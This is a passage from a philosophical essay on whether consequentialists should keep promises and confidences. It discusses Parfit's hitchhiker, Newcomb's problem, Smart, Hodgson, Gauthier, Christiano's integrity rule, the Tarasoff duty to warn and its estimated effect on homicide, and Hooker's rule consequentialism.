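Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to how the two stories are told, and suggest that refusing to pay also feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. But the moral difference may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently. The driver gave up time and petrol for a stranger, and a person who pays him out of gratitude or fairness isn't using FDT, so her willingness to pay is no evidence for leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem.

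How the driver makes his forecast also matters. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another person's decisions to judging them by reputation. But if the driver relies only on your record, you could keep every promise for years and then break this one, and his forecast would have been the same. Your choice in the city bears on his forecast, as it does in Newcomb's problem, only if he can tell how you will reason there.

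### A promise to a dying man

Paying the driver moves $1,000 from one person to another, and an act consequentialist cares only about where the money does more good. She would be tempted to withhold the fare only if the story included a better use for it.

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) described such a case. He has promised a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune, which Smart controls, to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital would do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken anyone's faith in promises. It may weaken his own habit of keeping them, and he will feel uncomfortable whenever he has to lie about what his friend asked for. Smart did not think these harms outweighed the good the hospital would do. He was fairly sure that in practice he would keep the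 promise, but held that he ought to break it.

He added that if you found out, perhaps from a note washed ashore in a bottle, it would be rational for you to condemn him. On his view, whether an act is right depends on its consequences, and whether to condemn it depends on the consequences of condemning it. Blaming people for breaking promises encourages people to keep them, so it can be useful to blame someone who was right to break one.

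The promisee in Smart's story is dead, and nobody is left on the island to disappoint. This removes the usual act-consequentialist reason for keeping a promise. The philosopher Liberman explains that, for straightforward act consequentialists, the obligation to keep a promise comes from the expectations it raises. They think we should keep it only to the extent that fulfilling those expectations has better results than disappointing them.

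Treating the choice as a policy doesn't necessarily favor keeping the promise, even if the friend could foresee perfectly what Smart would do. If Smart is someone who breaks such promises, the friend dies without the comfort of believing him, and the hospital gets the money. If Smart is someone who keeps them, the friend dies comforted, and the jockey club gets the money. Keeping the promise is the better policy only if a dying man's comfort is worth more than the extra good the hospital would do, which it presumably isn't when the fortune is large.

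The result changes if the friend still controls the fortune and will sign it over only to someone he trusts. If the hospital would do ten times as much good as the club, and we ignore the friend's comfort, being a promise-keeper is the better policy when the friend is more than ten times as likely to trust a keeper as a breaker. For the hitchhiker, the threshold was only 1.001 times, because her life is worth so much more than the fare. Policy-level reasoning supports keeping a promise only when the trust gained is worth more than what one gives up by keeping it.

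Smart's secrecy is also less complete than he assumed. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, notes that if people know that someone is a utilitarian, they can often work out when he will secretly make an exception for himself. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had seen this problem and concluded that utilitarians might also have to hide their views on secret exceptions. Smart published his own views in a philosophy journal, where his friends could read them.

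### Could known act utilitarians make promises at all?

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that promising would break down completely in a society of rational act utilitarians who knew each other to be such. Piper quotes and defends the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An act utilitarian keeps a promise only if keeping it has better consequences than breaking it.
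2. Having promised an act makes its consequences better only if the other person expects it more because of the promise.
3. The other person is rational, and so expects it more only if he believes that the promise has made its consequences better.
4. Each of them knows all this about the other, so neither can find a reason to start from.
5. The promise therefore gives the speaker no new reason to act and the hearer no new reason to expect anything.

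Hodgson made the same case about telling the truth. A statement is useful only if the hearer believes it, and the hearer has reason to believe it only if the speaker has reason to be truthful. A community of perfect act utilitarians would then lose most of the benefits of talking to one another, and so do worse by their own standard than people who keep their word.

David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). He imagined two act utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. The best result comes only if both press the same colour. One of them sends a message saying which she has pressed. Hodgson's reasoning implies that the message is worthless. Lewis thought that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that the two know only what he stipulates about them. They may also know that people like them are truthful whenever it is best for the hearer to have true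 beliefs. That is consistent with their being rational utilitarians, and once they know it, the hearer has reason to press the same button and the speaker has reason to be honest.

Allan Gibbard gave a similar answer about two utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis. Each will go to the court if the other is likely enough to be there, and a history of kept agreements makes this likely. Without such a history, they could keep an agreement in order to teach others what to expect.

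Piper objects that Lewis and Gibbard both assume what Hodgson denies. Lewis assumes truthfulness and Gibbard a record of kept agreements, but Hodgson asked how such practices could arise among people who reason only from utility. She adds that they make the problem too easy by limiting it to two options. Without a convention, someone who has "agreed" to play tennis might just as well walk the dog or do a headstand.

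Hodgson's circle has two consistent outcomes. If the hearer expects the promised act, performing it usually has the best consequences, so his expectation is justified. If he doesn't expect it, performing it may have no special value, so his doubt is justified too. Piper is right that utilitarianism alone doesn't select the first outcome, but Hodgson needs to show that it leads to the second, and he doesn't. If everyone became an act utilitarian tomorrow, they would still remember a lifetime of kept promises, which would give them good reason to keep relying on promises.

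Lewis's reply still doesn't help the hitchhiker. The people with the buttons want the same result, and once each expects the other to be honest, neither gains by lying. But once the hitchhiker is in the city, the driver's expectation doesn't make paying worthwhile, because the rescue it brought about is over. He may be upset if she doesn't pay, and if she is an act utilitarian, she will count that against refusing. But if the money would do enough good elsewhere, she will refuse even though he fully expects her to pay.

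Another argument in Hodgson's book fits her better. It concerns a single act utilitarian among non-utilitarians who know what he is and are rational enough to see what follows. Because they can predict that he will break his word whenever that would do more good, they don't rely on it, and he loses good results he could otherwise have achieved. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, makes a related point about groups. An act utilitarian treats other people's behaviour as something to react to, but they are moral agents too, and their beliefs about what they ought to do partly determine how they behave. A group whose members think about their options differently may bring about better outcomes than strict act utilitarians could.

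### From dispositions to integrity

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even a self-interested person has reason to keep agreements. He contrasted two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves her interests best on each occasion. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate, and she does so even when she could gain by cheating them, as long as she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated.

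If people's dispositions were invisible, cheats would do better, and if they were obvious, nobody would cooperate with a cheat. Gauthier supposed that people are in between, or "translucent", so that others can judge them better than by guessing but make mistakes. His calculation is easy to follow with Greene and Levinstein's prisoner's dilemma ($5 each for cooperating, $1 each for defecting, and $10 for a lone defector whose victim gets nothing). Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. Everyone else defects and gets $1. The expected payoffs from meeting a random person are:

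Constrained: $1 + r × m × $4 − (1 − r) × e × $1

Straightforward: $1 + r × e × $9

Constraint is advantageous if m ÷ e is greater than 9/4 + (1 − r) ÷ (4r), where m is the chance that constrained maximisers recognise each other, e is the chance that they are fooled, and r is the constrained share of the population. When half the population is constrained, m must be more than 2.5 times e. When only one person in ten is, m must be more than 4.5 times e. Being trustworthy is therefore most advantageous where many others are trustworthy and people are good at telling who is.

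A follower of CDT could agree so far, since acquiring the disposition causes others to treat her better. Gauthier went further and claimed that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act leaves the agent worse off. Parfit rejected this because he thought a theory could be true even if following it defeated its own aims. The toxin puzzle, in which someone is offered money just for intending to drink an unpleasant poison, raises the same doubt about whether a useful intention can justify a harmful act.

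The computer scientist Paul Christiano has offered consequentialists two versions of the idea. His *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013) describes a theory, T, which recommends whatever act would have the best consequences if T recommended it. Suppose a friend has told you a secret, and revealing it would now do a little good. If T recommended betraying confidences, your friend wouldn't have trusted you with the secret, so T recommends keeping it.

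Christiano argues that T cannot defeat its own aims, because if it recommended anything else, the consequences would by definition be worse. This is true, but T recommends keeping the secret only if your friend's trust depends on what T recommends. If he has never heard of T and can't tell how you reason, T gives the same advice as ordinary act consequentialism. The argument also doesn't explain why someone who already has the secret should follow T instead of doing the most good she still can.

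His second proposal is easier to apply. Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, says that he weighs the consequences of each option as usual, but pretends that picking an option causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who picks it. When he considers breaking a promise to you, he also counts the bad consequences of your having known that he would break it. If you have already told him a secret, he decides as if he did not yet know whether you would tell him.

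The rule requires paying the driver, but it doesn't require always keeping one's word. Christiano would probably lie if declining to answer a question would reveal what he wanted to hide. He thinks an absolute rule about promises is too strict, since the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make them. He also thinks it covers too little, because someone who honours only the literal content of his word isn't much of an ally. The rule also doesn't let him assume that he can control other people's thoughts. If two people are trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20, one person's picking 17 doesn't make the other pick it.

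Christiano's reason for acting on a pretence is that his choice is connected to each source of people's expectations of him. Those sources are his past behaviour, the behaviour of people like him, his reputation, reasoning about what he might do, and signs of his character. Suppose you judge him by the average conduct of a thousand similar people. If he breaks a promise, your opinion of him will fall only a thousandth as much as if you judged him alone, but your opinion of all thousand will fall by that amount. If he cares about the others too, the total harm is about the same.

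This works only for conduct that somebody observes. A secret breach doesn't enter anyone's average, so only Christiano's reasons about prediction and shared reasoning still count against it. He notes that some of his reasons apply only to someone who, like him, follows updateless decision theory, and not to a follower of CDT.

### When a small chance of detection is enough

Christiano has another argument about ordinary secrets, which a follower of CDT can accept. Suppose that Alice has either a 50 percent or a 5 percent chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly. Christiano thinks that if she does notice, she will react about ten times as strongly in the second case, for three reasons. She needs a penalty ten times as large to deter Bob equally. She also has only a tenth as many observations of how people behave when they are unlikely to be caught, so she learns nearly ten times as much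 from each one. And people find cheating especially revealing when it was likely to stay hidden. If Bob loses 100 units of trust when Alice notices a breach that she had a 50 percent chance of noticing, his expected loss is 50. At 5 percent, his expected loss is still 50 if he would lose 1,000 units when she notices.

One commenter doubted that people react this way. Alice usually can't tell how likely Bob thought he was to be caught, and angry people don't scale their anger to the odds of detection. Even if Christiano is right about 5 percent, Bob has a limited amount of trust to lose. If he has 1,000 units, his expected loss falls to 5 units at a 0.5 percent chance of detection, and to 0.1 units at 1 in 10,000. The chance that someone will find Smart's note in a bottle is probably closer to 1 in 10,000. Christiano accepts that the argument fails when nobody could ever find out, but thinks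 such cases are very rare, because others must have no way to learn of the act or foresee it.

The same commenter complained that these are ordinary consequentialist reasons for honesty and don't support the particular rule Christiano proposed. The complaint is largely fair. Those reasons would lead a careful act consequentialist to keep more promises than her critics suppose, but they don't show that she should imagine everyone knowing what she does. Christiano's remaining case for the rule is practical. He grants that perfect integrity may be slightly more than his own interests require, but argues that it is good for the people around him and that following a simple rule is easier than calculating when he can get away with less.

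Hoffman (2017), in *Taking integrity literally*, considered the case where the people who know what you are like are murderers. A woman can't hide Anne Frank's family from the Nazis if everyone knows she is the kind of person who hides people. Christiano answered that she need only imagine her neighbours knowing that she would act subversively if she were a political dissident. Hoffman replied that letting people know even this would be dangerous under a regime that distrusted anyone with independent principles. He thought her neighbours' disappointment should have little or no moral weight, and that a rule based on what others would think needs a principled way to exclude hostile groups. Without one, the rule can count the victims' need for secrecy as a reason against helping them.

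Six years after the post, Christiano still broadly endorsed it but was less confident about the whole subject. He had once thought consequences were the only standard for judging such principles. He now took other moral intuitions more seriously, and suspected that his attempts to derive them all from consequences had involved some motivated reasoning. He was also much less willing to retaliate against people who had wronged him. But he found several consequentialist arguments for ordinary morality stronger than before, and still thought behaving with integrity was an unusually robust conclusion.

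### Giving up money that is already yours

Schwarz (2018) makes the most direct objection to all these proposals in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, considers someone who can see a million dollars in one transparent box and a thousand in the other. She knows she will get $1,001,000 if she takes both and $1,000,000 if she takes only the million. FDT tells her to leave the thousand because the million probably wouldn't be there if she were the kind of person who takes both. Schwarz replies that the million is there, and that she can no longer choose what would have happened otherwise. The same argument applies to the hitchhiker who has reached the city.

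Smart had made a similar complaint about rules. He imagined a nautical almanac that gives a ship's true position in 99 percent of cases, and a navigator who has time to calculate it exactly. If her calculation disagrees with the almanac and she is sure of it, she would be foolish to follow the almanac. The analogy suits rules that only save time or guard against error. It fits the hitchhiker less well, because the way hitchhikers reason affects whether the driver stops, while a navigator's reasoning has no effect on the stars. This difference doesn't affect Schwarz's objection, because the driver has already stopped by the time the hitchhiker decides whether to keep the promise.

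Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. The first is that people who expected to face the transparent boxes would commit in advance to taking only one if they could, so they should take only one even if they made no such commitment. The second is that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box, and a rational person shouldn't expect to be worse off for learning something. The third, which they rely on most, is that followers of FDT end up richer.

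Schwarz thinks the truth of this last claim depends on which people we compare. Among people who have reached the city, those who keep the fare are $1,000 better off than those who pay it, but among people dying in the desert, those who would pay do far better on average. The first comparison is limited to a given choice, however the agent came to face it, while the second includes the effect of her disposition on which choices she gets to face. Schwarz thinks the first is the better test of a decision theory, but admits he can't prove it.

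A commenter answered that cases in which followers of CDT do better are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if it is very good. This is right about the desert case, where a driver with 99 percent accuracy brings to the city only one in a hundred of the people who would refuse to pay. Schwarz replied that his cases all involve fallible predictors, so a hitchhiker can find herself safe and unwilling to pay. The rarity of such hitchhikers doesn't settle what she should do once she is in the city.

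He also described a case in which he thinks FDT does worse even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children, and he has a worse life than a follower of CDT would. He gives up his happiness because of a decision his father has already made, whereas the driver's forecast is at least about the person in front of him.

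Neither side can refute the other without assuming its own view of what an agent should hold fixed. The argument from commitment shows that, before the driver stops, the hitchhiker has excellent reason to become someone who will pay. It doesn't follow that she has reason to pay afterwards, unless one already accepts that a disposition worth having is worth acting on. To be consistent, an act consequentialist who uses CDT should want very much to be someone who will pay, but regard the payment itself as a mistake.

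Schwarz suggests keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. If keeping her word matters more to a person than $1,000, she should pay according to CDT, and a driver who can judge character will see that she will. Schwarz thinks that a well-designed agent for a world like ours would follow CDT and care about what happens to other people. It would still take both boxes from Newcomb's being, but people almost never meet such beings. An impartial consequentialist, however, already cares about the driver's welfare and may still think that the hospital needs the money more. In that case, she would pay only if she also cared about keeping the promise for its own sake, which would change her account of the good.

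### Would anyone trust a calculated promise?

The post *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) recommends this kind of change. Its example is a choice between two excellent surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never murder a patient for organs, because he finds the idea abhorrent and almost unthinkable. Bob wouldn't either, because he thinks the risk of being caught is too great. Most people would presumably choose Andrew, since he would have to abandon his whole morality before he killed a patient, whereas Bob would only have to misjudge the risk or correctly see that there was none.

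This is also a problem for Christiano's rule. Someone who keeps promises because integrity is useful might one day come across a clever argument that it isn't useful in your case. The post therefore suggests that consequentialists who want others to trust them should come to value integrity for itself, or adopt firm limits on what they will do. The change has to be nearly irrevocable, because other people will discount a commitment that the person who made it would drop for a good enough reason.

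Readers asked why Bob couldn't pretend to be like Andrew. The usual answer was that people discuss their moral views openly and are fairly good at reading one another. A lie might make Andrew angry, while Bob would show only calculated disapproval. But one reader pointed out that a consequentialist can be sincerely outraged by the harm that such killings would do. People may then be unable to tell the two apart by their outrage, and Bob would gain less from changing.

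It is also unclear how Bob could change. The same reader compared his position to Pascal's wager, where seeing that a belief would be useful doesn't produce the belief. The post's only practical suggestion is to stop overriding one's ordinary moral intuitions. That may be enough for many people, who, like Smart, already expect that they would keep a promise their theory tells them to break. For them, the change makes things worse only when keeping their word does less good than breaking it, as on the island, where keeping it means giving up whatever the hospital would have done with the money.

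## A therapist who could break confidentiality to save a life

Therapists promise patients confidentiality, and patients tell them things they would hide from almost anyone else. If a patient talks about killing someone, passing on the threat could save a life. But if patients learn that therapists do this, some will keep such thoughts to themselves and others will never come. The secret surgeon faced a similar problem, but nobody could measure how much her willingness to kill would reduce trust. Therapists break confidences openly, and American states have adopted different laws about it at different times, so an economist was able to estimate the effect.

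### The duty to warn

Prosenjit Poddar was a graduate student at Berkeley, infatuated with a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. Justice Tobriner's opinion in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) recounts what her parents alleged happened next. Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill her. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but soon released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar stopped going to therapy, and two months later, on October 27, 1969, he killed Tarasoff.

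Her parents sued. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must warn people whom their patients endanger. The court reheard the case and widened the duty in 1976. Under Justice Tobriner's opinion, which three other justices joined, a therapist who finds that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police. Justice Clark dissented, predicting that the duty would keep potentially violent people out of treatment and so increase violence.

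Most other states followed California. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, cite a count of 33 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 11 that allow but do not require them to break confidentiality, and 6 that give no guidance. California changed its law again in 2013, and therapists there now have only a duty to protect, according to *No duty to warn in California* (2014). They are immune from lawsuits if they warn the victim and the police, but they may protect the victim in another way if they think a warning would make the patient more dangerous.

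Whether a duty to warn saves lives depends on how many patients it discourages from confiding in their therapists. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose 1,000 patients a year are seriously thinking of killing someone.

| What happens | Chance that the patient kills |
|---|---|
| The patient tells nobody | 5% |
| The patient tells a therapist, who treats him and keeps the secret | 2% |
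| The patient tells a therapist, who treats him and warns the victim | 1% |

If therapists keep secrets and all 1,000 patients talk, 20 people die. If the law requires warnings and a share f of the patients therefore say nothing, the number of deaths is 1,000 × (0.05 × f + 0.01 × (1 − f)), or 10 + 40f. The law causes more deaths than it prevents when f is above one quarter.

The calculation is different for a therapist whose patient has already told her of a threat. Warning the victim lowers the chance of a killing from 2 percent to 1 percent, which saves 0.01 lives. Each further patient who hears of the warning and decides to say nothing adds 0.03 expected deaths, because his chance of killing rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. She should therefore stay silent if she expects her warning to silence more than a third of a patient on average. But if her patient has a 50 percent chance of killing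 and a warning would cut it to 10 percent, the warning saves 0.4 lives, and it would have to silence more than 13 other dangerous patients to do more harm than good. One warning is unlikely to do that. She may therefore be right to warn even in a state where a law requiring every therapist to warn would lead to more deaths.

### What happened to homicide

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated the effect of these laws on homicide. In an earlier version of the study, part of a dissertation called *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), the basic equation was:

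log of homicide rate = α × M + β × D + controls + state effect + year effect + error

M is 1 in any year when a state requires therapists to warn and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 in any year when a state merely permits a warning and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana always having more murders than Vermont, and the year effect removes national trends. α measures how much a state's homicide rate changed when it adopted a mandatory duty, relative to changes in other states. The homicide figures came from death certificates for 1981 to 2003. Edwards also controlled for unemployment, alcohol taxes, police spending, signs of cocaine use and many other things that might affect homicide.

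Mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 5 percent. In a state of ten million people, that is 40 extra deaths a year.

States might have adopted the duty because violence was already rising, which would produce the same pattern. Edwards replied that the laws had no apparent effect on car theft, larceny, robbery or manslaughter, which a general rise in crime should also have affected. Edwards also pointed out that in many states the duty came from judges deciding civil lawsuits, who hardly mentioned crime in their published opinions. These answers are reasonable, but they can't rule out a cause that affected only murder. The crack epidemic is the obvious candidate, because it hit different states at different times and Edwards had only rough measures of it. Econometricians have since shown that this kind of comparison can also be misleading when states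 adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time.

The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. Edwards cites a British figure that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 percent of homicides. If the American share is similar, the estimate implies that the duty to warn causes extra killings equal to half the number these people already commit. That is possible, since therapy may prevent many killings that nobody can count, but it is a very large effect for a rule that concerns only patients who make serious threats.

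It is also unclear how the laws would have this effect. Patients might hide their violent thoughts or avoid therapy, or therapists might turn away patients who could get them sued. In surveys that Edwards reviews, 25 percent of therapists in 1978 said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and 60 percent in 1993 thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive topics. But therapists dislike the duty because it exposes them to lawsuits, so they have a motive to exaggerate. Their answers also don't measure the share of dangerous patients who kept silent, which is f in the calculation above.

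Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9 percent more teenage suicides in states with these laws and no change among adults. The teenage increase fits the idea that the laws damage treatment. But if they drove large numbers of people away from therapy altogether, adult suicides should have risen too, so that seems less likely. If the homicide result is right, the more likely explanation is that a small group of dangerous patients talk less or find it harder to get treatment.

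How therapists give warnings may matter as much as whether they give them. Johnson and colleagues report that therapists who talked to the patient before warning anyone saw either no effect on the relationship or a good one, while warnings given without that conversation did harm. A law that required the conversation might save most of the lives that warnings can save while discouraging fewer patients from talking, but nobody has measured the effect of such a law on homicide.

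HIV testing raises the same problem. A doctor learns that a patient is infected and won't tell his partner. Telling the partner might prevent an infection, but if people expect clinics to do this, some will avoid the test. They then go without treatment, which would have protected their own health and made them far less likely to infect anyone. Suppose telling a partner prevents 0.1 infections on average, and each infected person who avoids testing infects 0.5 more people than he would have if tested. A policy of telling partners then causes more infections than it prevents if it deters more than one infected person from testing for every five partners told.

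Public health officials can avoid much of this conflict by telling a partner that they may have been exposed without naming the patient, and some clinics test people anonymously. The partner may still guess who it was, but the patient has less to fear. A therapist cannot do this, because a warning that an unnamed person may want to kill you is of little use.

In both cases, ordinary causes reduce patients' trust. A state passes a law, and therapists learn about it and tell their patients, often in a form that patients sign at the start. Some patients then say less. Passing the law is an act with consequences, so an act consequentialist who uses CDT can count these effects when she decides how to vote on it. Hooker writes in *Acts or rules?* that act and rule utilitarians assess laws and social policies in essentially the same way. They disagree about single acts, such as one therapist's decision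 about one patient.

### Deciding inside a practice

John Rawls argued in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) that someone who acts within a practice is not free to decide each case by its consequences. He separated justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. A legislator can rightly judge the practice of punishment by whether it does society any good, but a judge's office requires her to decide whether the defendant broke the law, not whether punishing him would be useful.

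Rawls used "practice" to mean an activity whose rules create the roles and moves within it, as the rules of baseball do. A batter who has had three strikes can't ask for a fourth by arguing that it would be best on the whole. People would assume he didn't know the rules. Rawls thought that someone misunderstands promising in the same way if she claims she may break a promise simply because that would be best on the whole, since the point of a promise is to give up the freedom to decide like that later. A promise of confidentiality has the same point.

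Rawls used this distinction to answer the charge that a utilitarian would punish an innocent person whenever it was useful. He asked readers to imagine an institution, which he called "telishment", whose officials may arrange the trial and conviction of someone they know to be innocent. They may do this only during a wave of similar crimes, and only when they think it would be best for society. Rawls concluded that such an institution would very probably do more harm than good. It is hard to see how anyone could check the officials' power while keeping the public deceived. People would never know whether a convict was guilty, and they would wonder whether they might be next.

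This resembles the argument that patients would avoid a hospital whose surgeons were willing to kill, but it doesn't require the public to deduce how a judge secretly reasons, because an institution has published powers and many employees. Since the argument depends on these public features, it doesn't settle what a single official should do. A judge who frames one innocent man to stop a riot doesn't create an institution of telishment. Rawls can correctly say that her office gives her no right to frame him, but she is still able to do it.

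The therapist, likewise, can understand confidentiality perfectly well and still call to warn someone. Rawls shows that she couldn't defend the call as a move that the practice allows, but a consequentialist also wants to know why she should keep to the practice when a life is at stake. In a state with a duty to warn, the question doesn't arise in this form, because the practice already contains the exception and her warning breaks no rule. Someone still has to decide which exceptions a practice should contain, and what a person should do when it lacks one that would save a life.

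### Hooker's code and the charge of rule worship

Hooker has worked out the most detailed answer to both questions. In his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would be best for 90 percent of each new generation to internalise. People who have internalised a rule against lying, for example, are disposed not to lie, feel guilty when they do and resent it in others. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020), the code forbids attacking people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. It requires people to take special care of their children and friends, and to do some good for everyone else. It also requires them to prevent disasters, even by breaking the other rules, as long as the sacrifice isn't too great.

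Nearly all consequentialists agree that people should normally decide by rules like these. Working out the best act each time takes knowledge that people usually lack and time that would often do more good if spent on something else. People also make mistakes in their own favour, and others who know this will trust them less. A therapist judging whether an angry patient is serious has most of these problems. Hooker, unlike act consequentialists, holds that the rules also determine which acts are right.

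Smart, who made the comparison with a navigator and her almanac, thought this was rule worship. Rajczi's *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes him as saying that he could see why having the best results was a reason to do an act, but not why belonging to a class of acts that usually have the best results was a reason. If a therapist knows that this warning will save a life and do no harm, learning that warnings in general do harm doesn't help her decide.

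Hooker replies by pointing to the rule about preventing disasters. His theory never requires anyone to keep a small promise when someone would die as a result, because the best code would require breaking it. The rule also doesn't turn his theory into act consequentialism, since it applies only when a great deal is at stake. Hooker's code still forbids a lie that would do slightly more good than the truth, which an act consequentialist would tell.

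This works well for small promises but not for the therapist. Hooker gives a death as an example of a disaster, so the disaster rule seems to require her to warn. But if everyone internalised the code, patients would know that their therapists would report threats. If Edwards's estimate is right, more people would then die than if therapists kept quiet. The best code would therefore need an exception to the disaster rule for therapists, and a therapist who followed it would let someone die whom she could have saved. Hooker could defend this by pointing to the lives that confidentiality saves across all therapists. Smart would answer that this therapist's silence today saves none of them. The disaster rule is a weaker reply to the charge of rule worship when the rule it would override, here confidentiality, prevents deaths by keeping people's trust.

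### Is it incoherent to forbid the best act?

The incoherence objection is that rule consequentialists choose rules for the good they do, but then tell people to follow them even when breaking them would do more good. Rajczi gives the example of a judge who could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent person. If only good results matter, and they are the whole reason for the rule against convicting the innocent, it seems arbitrary to ignore them when judging the conviction itself.

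Hooker argues for his theory by comparing moral theories with people's considered moral beliefs. He claims that his explains those beliefs better than its rivals do and gives them an impartial basis. He denies that it starts from the aim of doing as much good as possible. Someone who accepts it may instead want above all to act in ways she can defend impartially to everyone. She can then follow the best code without contradicting herself, even when another act would do more good.

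Rajczi accepts that this answers the usual form of the objection but thinks a related form remains. Hooker still ranks codes by how much good they produce, which suggests that more good is better. If people have a moral reason to bring about an outcome because it is better, then the judge has most moral reason to convict, even if the code forbids it. A rule consequentialist can deny that all moral reasons come from good outcomes, but then needs to explain where the others come from. Rajczi considers this a real drawback, though not a fatal one, and would weigh it against the drawbacks of rival theories.

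Hooker's defence is also unavailable to anyone who became a consequentialist because she thinks only outcomes matter. *Rule Consequentialism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) concedes that the defence is less convincing to someone who starts from that premise. An act consequentialist therapist would need to change her basic view of morality before she could use Hooker's defence, and her patient's threat gives her no reason to do so.

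Act consequentialism has its own awkward split between how to decide, what is right and whom to blame. Hooker imagines that your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and you tell her so because you follow the rule against lying, as act consequentialists recommend for everyday decisions. The truth annoys her and does no good, while a lie would have gone unnoticed. Act consequentialists must say that you decided in the right way but did the wrong thing. They may also have to say that others should blame you, if blaming you would do some good. This advice is strange but consistent, because the three questions are different. Hooker avoids the split by using the rules to answer all three.

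### Exceptions that other people can foresee

The third traditional objection is that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. David Lyons gave its best-known statement in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Applied to confidentiality, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the rule "keep your patients' secrets" and a case in which breaking it would do more good.
2. The rule "keep your patients' secrets, except in cases like this" has better results, because it leads to a better act here and the same acts everywhere else.
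3. The same is true of every other case in which breaking the rule would do more good, so the best rule contains an exception for each of them.
4. That rule always requires the act that does the most good, which is what act consequentialism requires.

Hooker replies that a code should be judged by what happens when people accept it, which includes more than the acts it leads to. Every exception makes a code harder to teach. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complicated code would be worth 5 units more than a simple one once people had accepted it. But getting them to accept it uses up 7 units, compared with 1 for the simple code, so the simple code is better by 1 unit overall.

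The laws on warning have these drawbacks in practice. According to Johnson and colleagues, most states require a threat to be imminent, but commentators disagree about whether this means a few days, a few weeks or several months. Research from the first 20 years after the ruling found that many therapists had heard of the case but misunderstood what their own state's law required.

Exceptions also reduce trust, as the comparison with Newcomb's problem helps show. Step 2 assumes that adding an exception changes only what people do in the cases it covers. A two-boxer makes the same assumption about the being's prediction. In the version with transparent boxes, suppose someone adds "except when the million is already there" to the rule "leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full". The exception cancels the whole rule, and the being can foresee this, so adding it loses far more than the $1,000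 it seems to gain each time it applies. If the being is 99 percent accurate, someone who adds the exception gets $11,000 on average, compared with $990,010 for someone who follows the original rule and takes the $1,000 only when she finds the large box empty.

A therapist's exception could be just as precise. She might keep secrets except when a warning would certainly save a life and nobody would find out who gave it. No single use of this exception would reduce anyone's trust. But if most therapists had internalised it, patients would know about it, because they would have grown up with the same code. Suppose that such warnings would save five lives a year among the 1,000 dangerous patients in the earlier example. Each patient who stays silent results in an average of 0.03 deaths, so the exception would do more harm than good if knowing about it led at least 167 of them to stay silent.

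This is a good answer to the collapse objection, though it blocks only exceptions that people would foresee and mind. An exception for a patient who has asked the therapist to call the police wouldn't reduce trust, so the best code should include it. An exception that silenced only 20 of the 1,000 patients and saved five lives would also be worth having. The best code will therefore be closer to act consequentialism than a list of simple prohibitions would be, but the two won't match.

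The comparison with Newcomb's problem supports Hooker's way of choosing rules more than his view of what an individual should do. The being in Newcomb's problem responds to the actual chooser, whereas Hooker's test concerns an imagined society. A therapist today may have a private exception that no patient suspects and few other therapists share. Her exception doesn't reduce patients' trust, though it would reduce it greatly if every therapist had it. Christiano's integrity rule also relies on an imagined situation, because she would have to decide as if her patients knew about the exception, even if they don't. If she cares only about what will actually happen, neither test gives her a reason to stay silent.

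### Why 90 percent?

Hooker's figure of 90 percent acceptance is a compromise. If everyone accepted the best code, there would be no crime and the code would need no rules about punishment, so he needs a figure below 100 percent. But he also wants moral rules to be rules for a whole society, so the figure can't be far below 100. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these reasons don't favour 90 percent over 89 or 91.

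The philosopher Michael Ridge objected that nothing so arbitrary should determine what is right, and that rules designed for 90 percent acceptance may work badly when far fewer people accept them. He proposed choosing the code with the highest average value across all levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, answered with a simplified example in which the average gives a strange result:

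| Share who accept the code | Value of code A | Value of code B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 323 |
| 50% | 100 | −10 |
| 1% | 100 | −10 |
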